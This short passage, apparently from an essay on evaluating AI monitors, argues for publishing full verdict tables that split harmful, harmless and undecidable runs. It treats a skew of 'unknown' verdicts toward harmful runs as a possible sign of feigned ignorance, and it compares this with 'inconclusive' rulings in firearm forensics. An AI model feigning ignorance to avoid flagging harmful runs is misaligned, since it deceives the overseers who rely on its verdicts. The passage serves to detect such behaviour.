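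A developer should therefore publish the full table of verdicts, with separate columns for harmful runs, harmless runs and runs that the evidence cannot settle. Readers can then weigh each kind of mistake for themselves. The table would also show whether "unknown" is more common for harmful runs than for harmless ones, as "inconclusive" was more common for different guns. Such a difference could be a sign of feigned ignorance.

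The wording of the verdict also matters, because a developer can score a stated reason such as "the log is missing" as right or wrong, while "I cannot tell" is closer to the withheld judgement that Arkes and Koehler describe.
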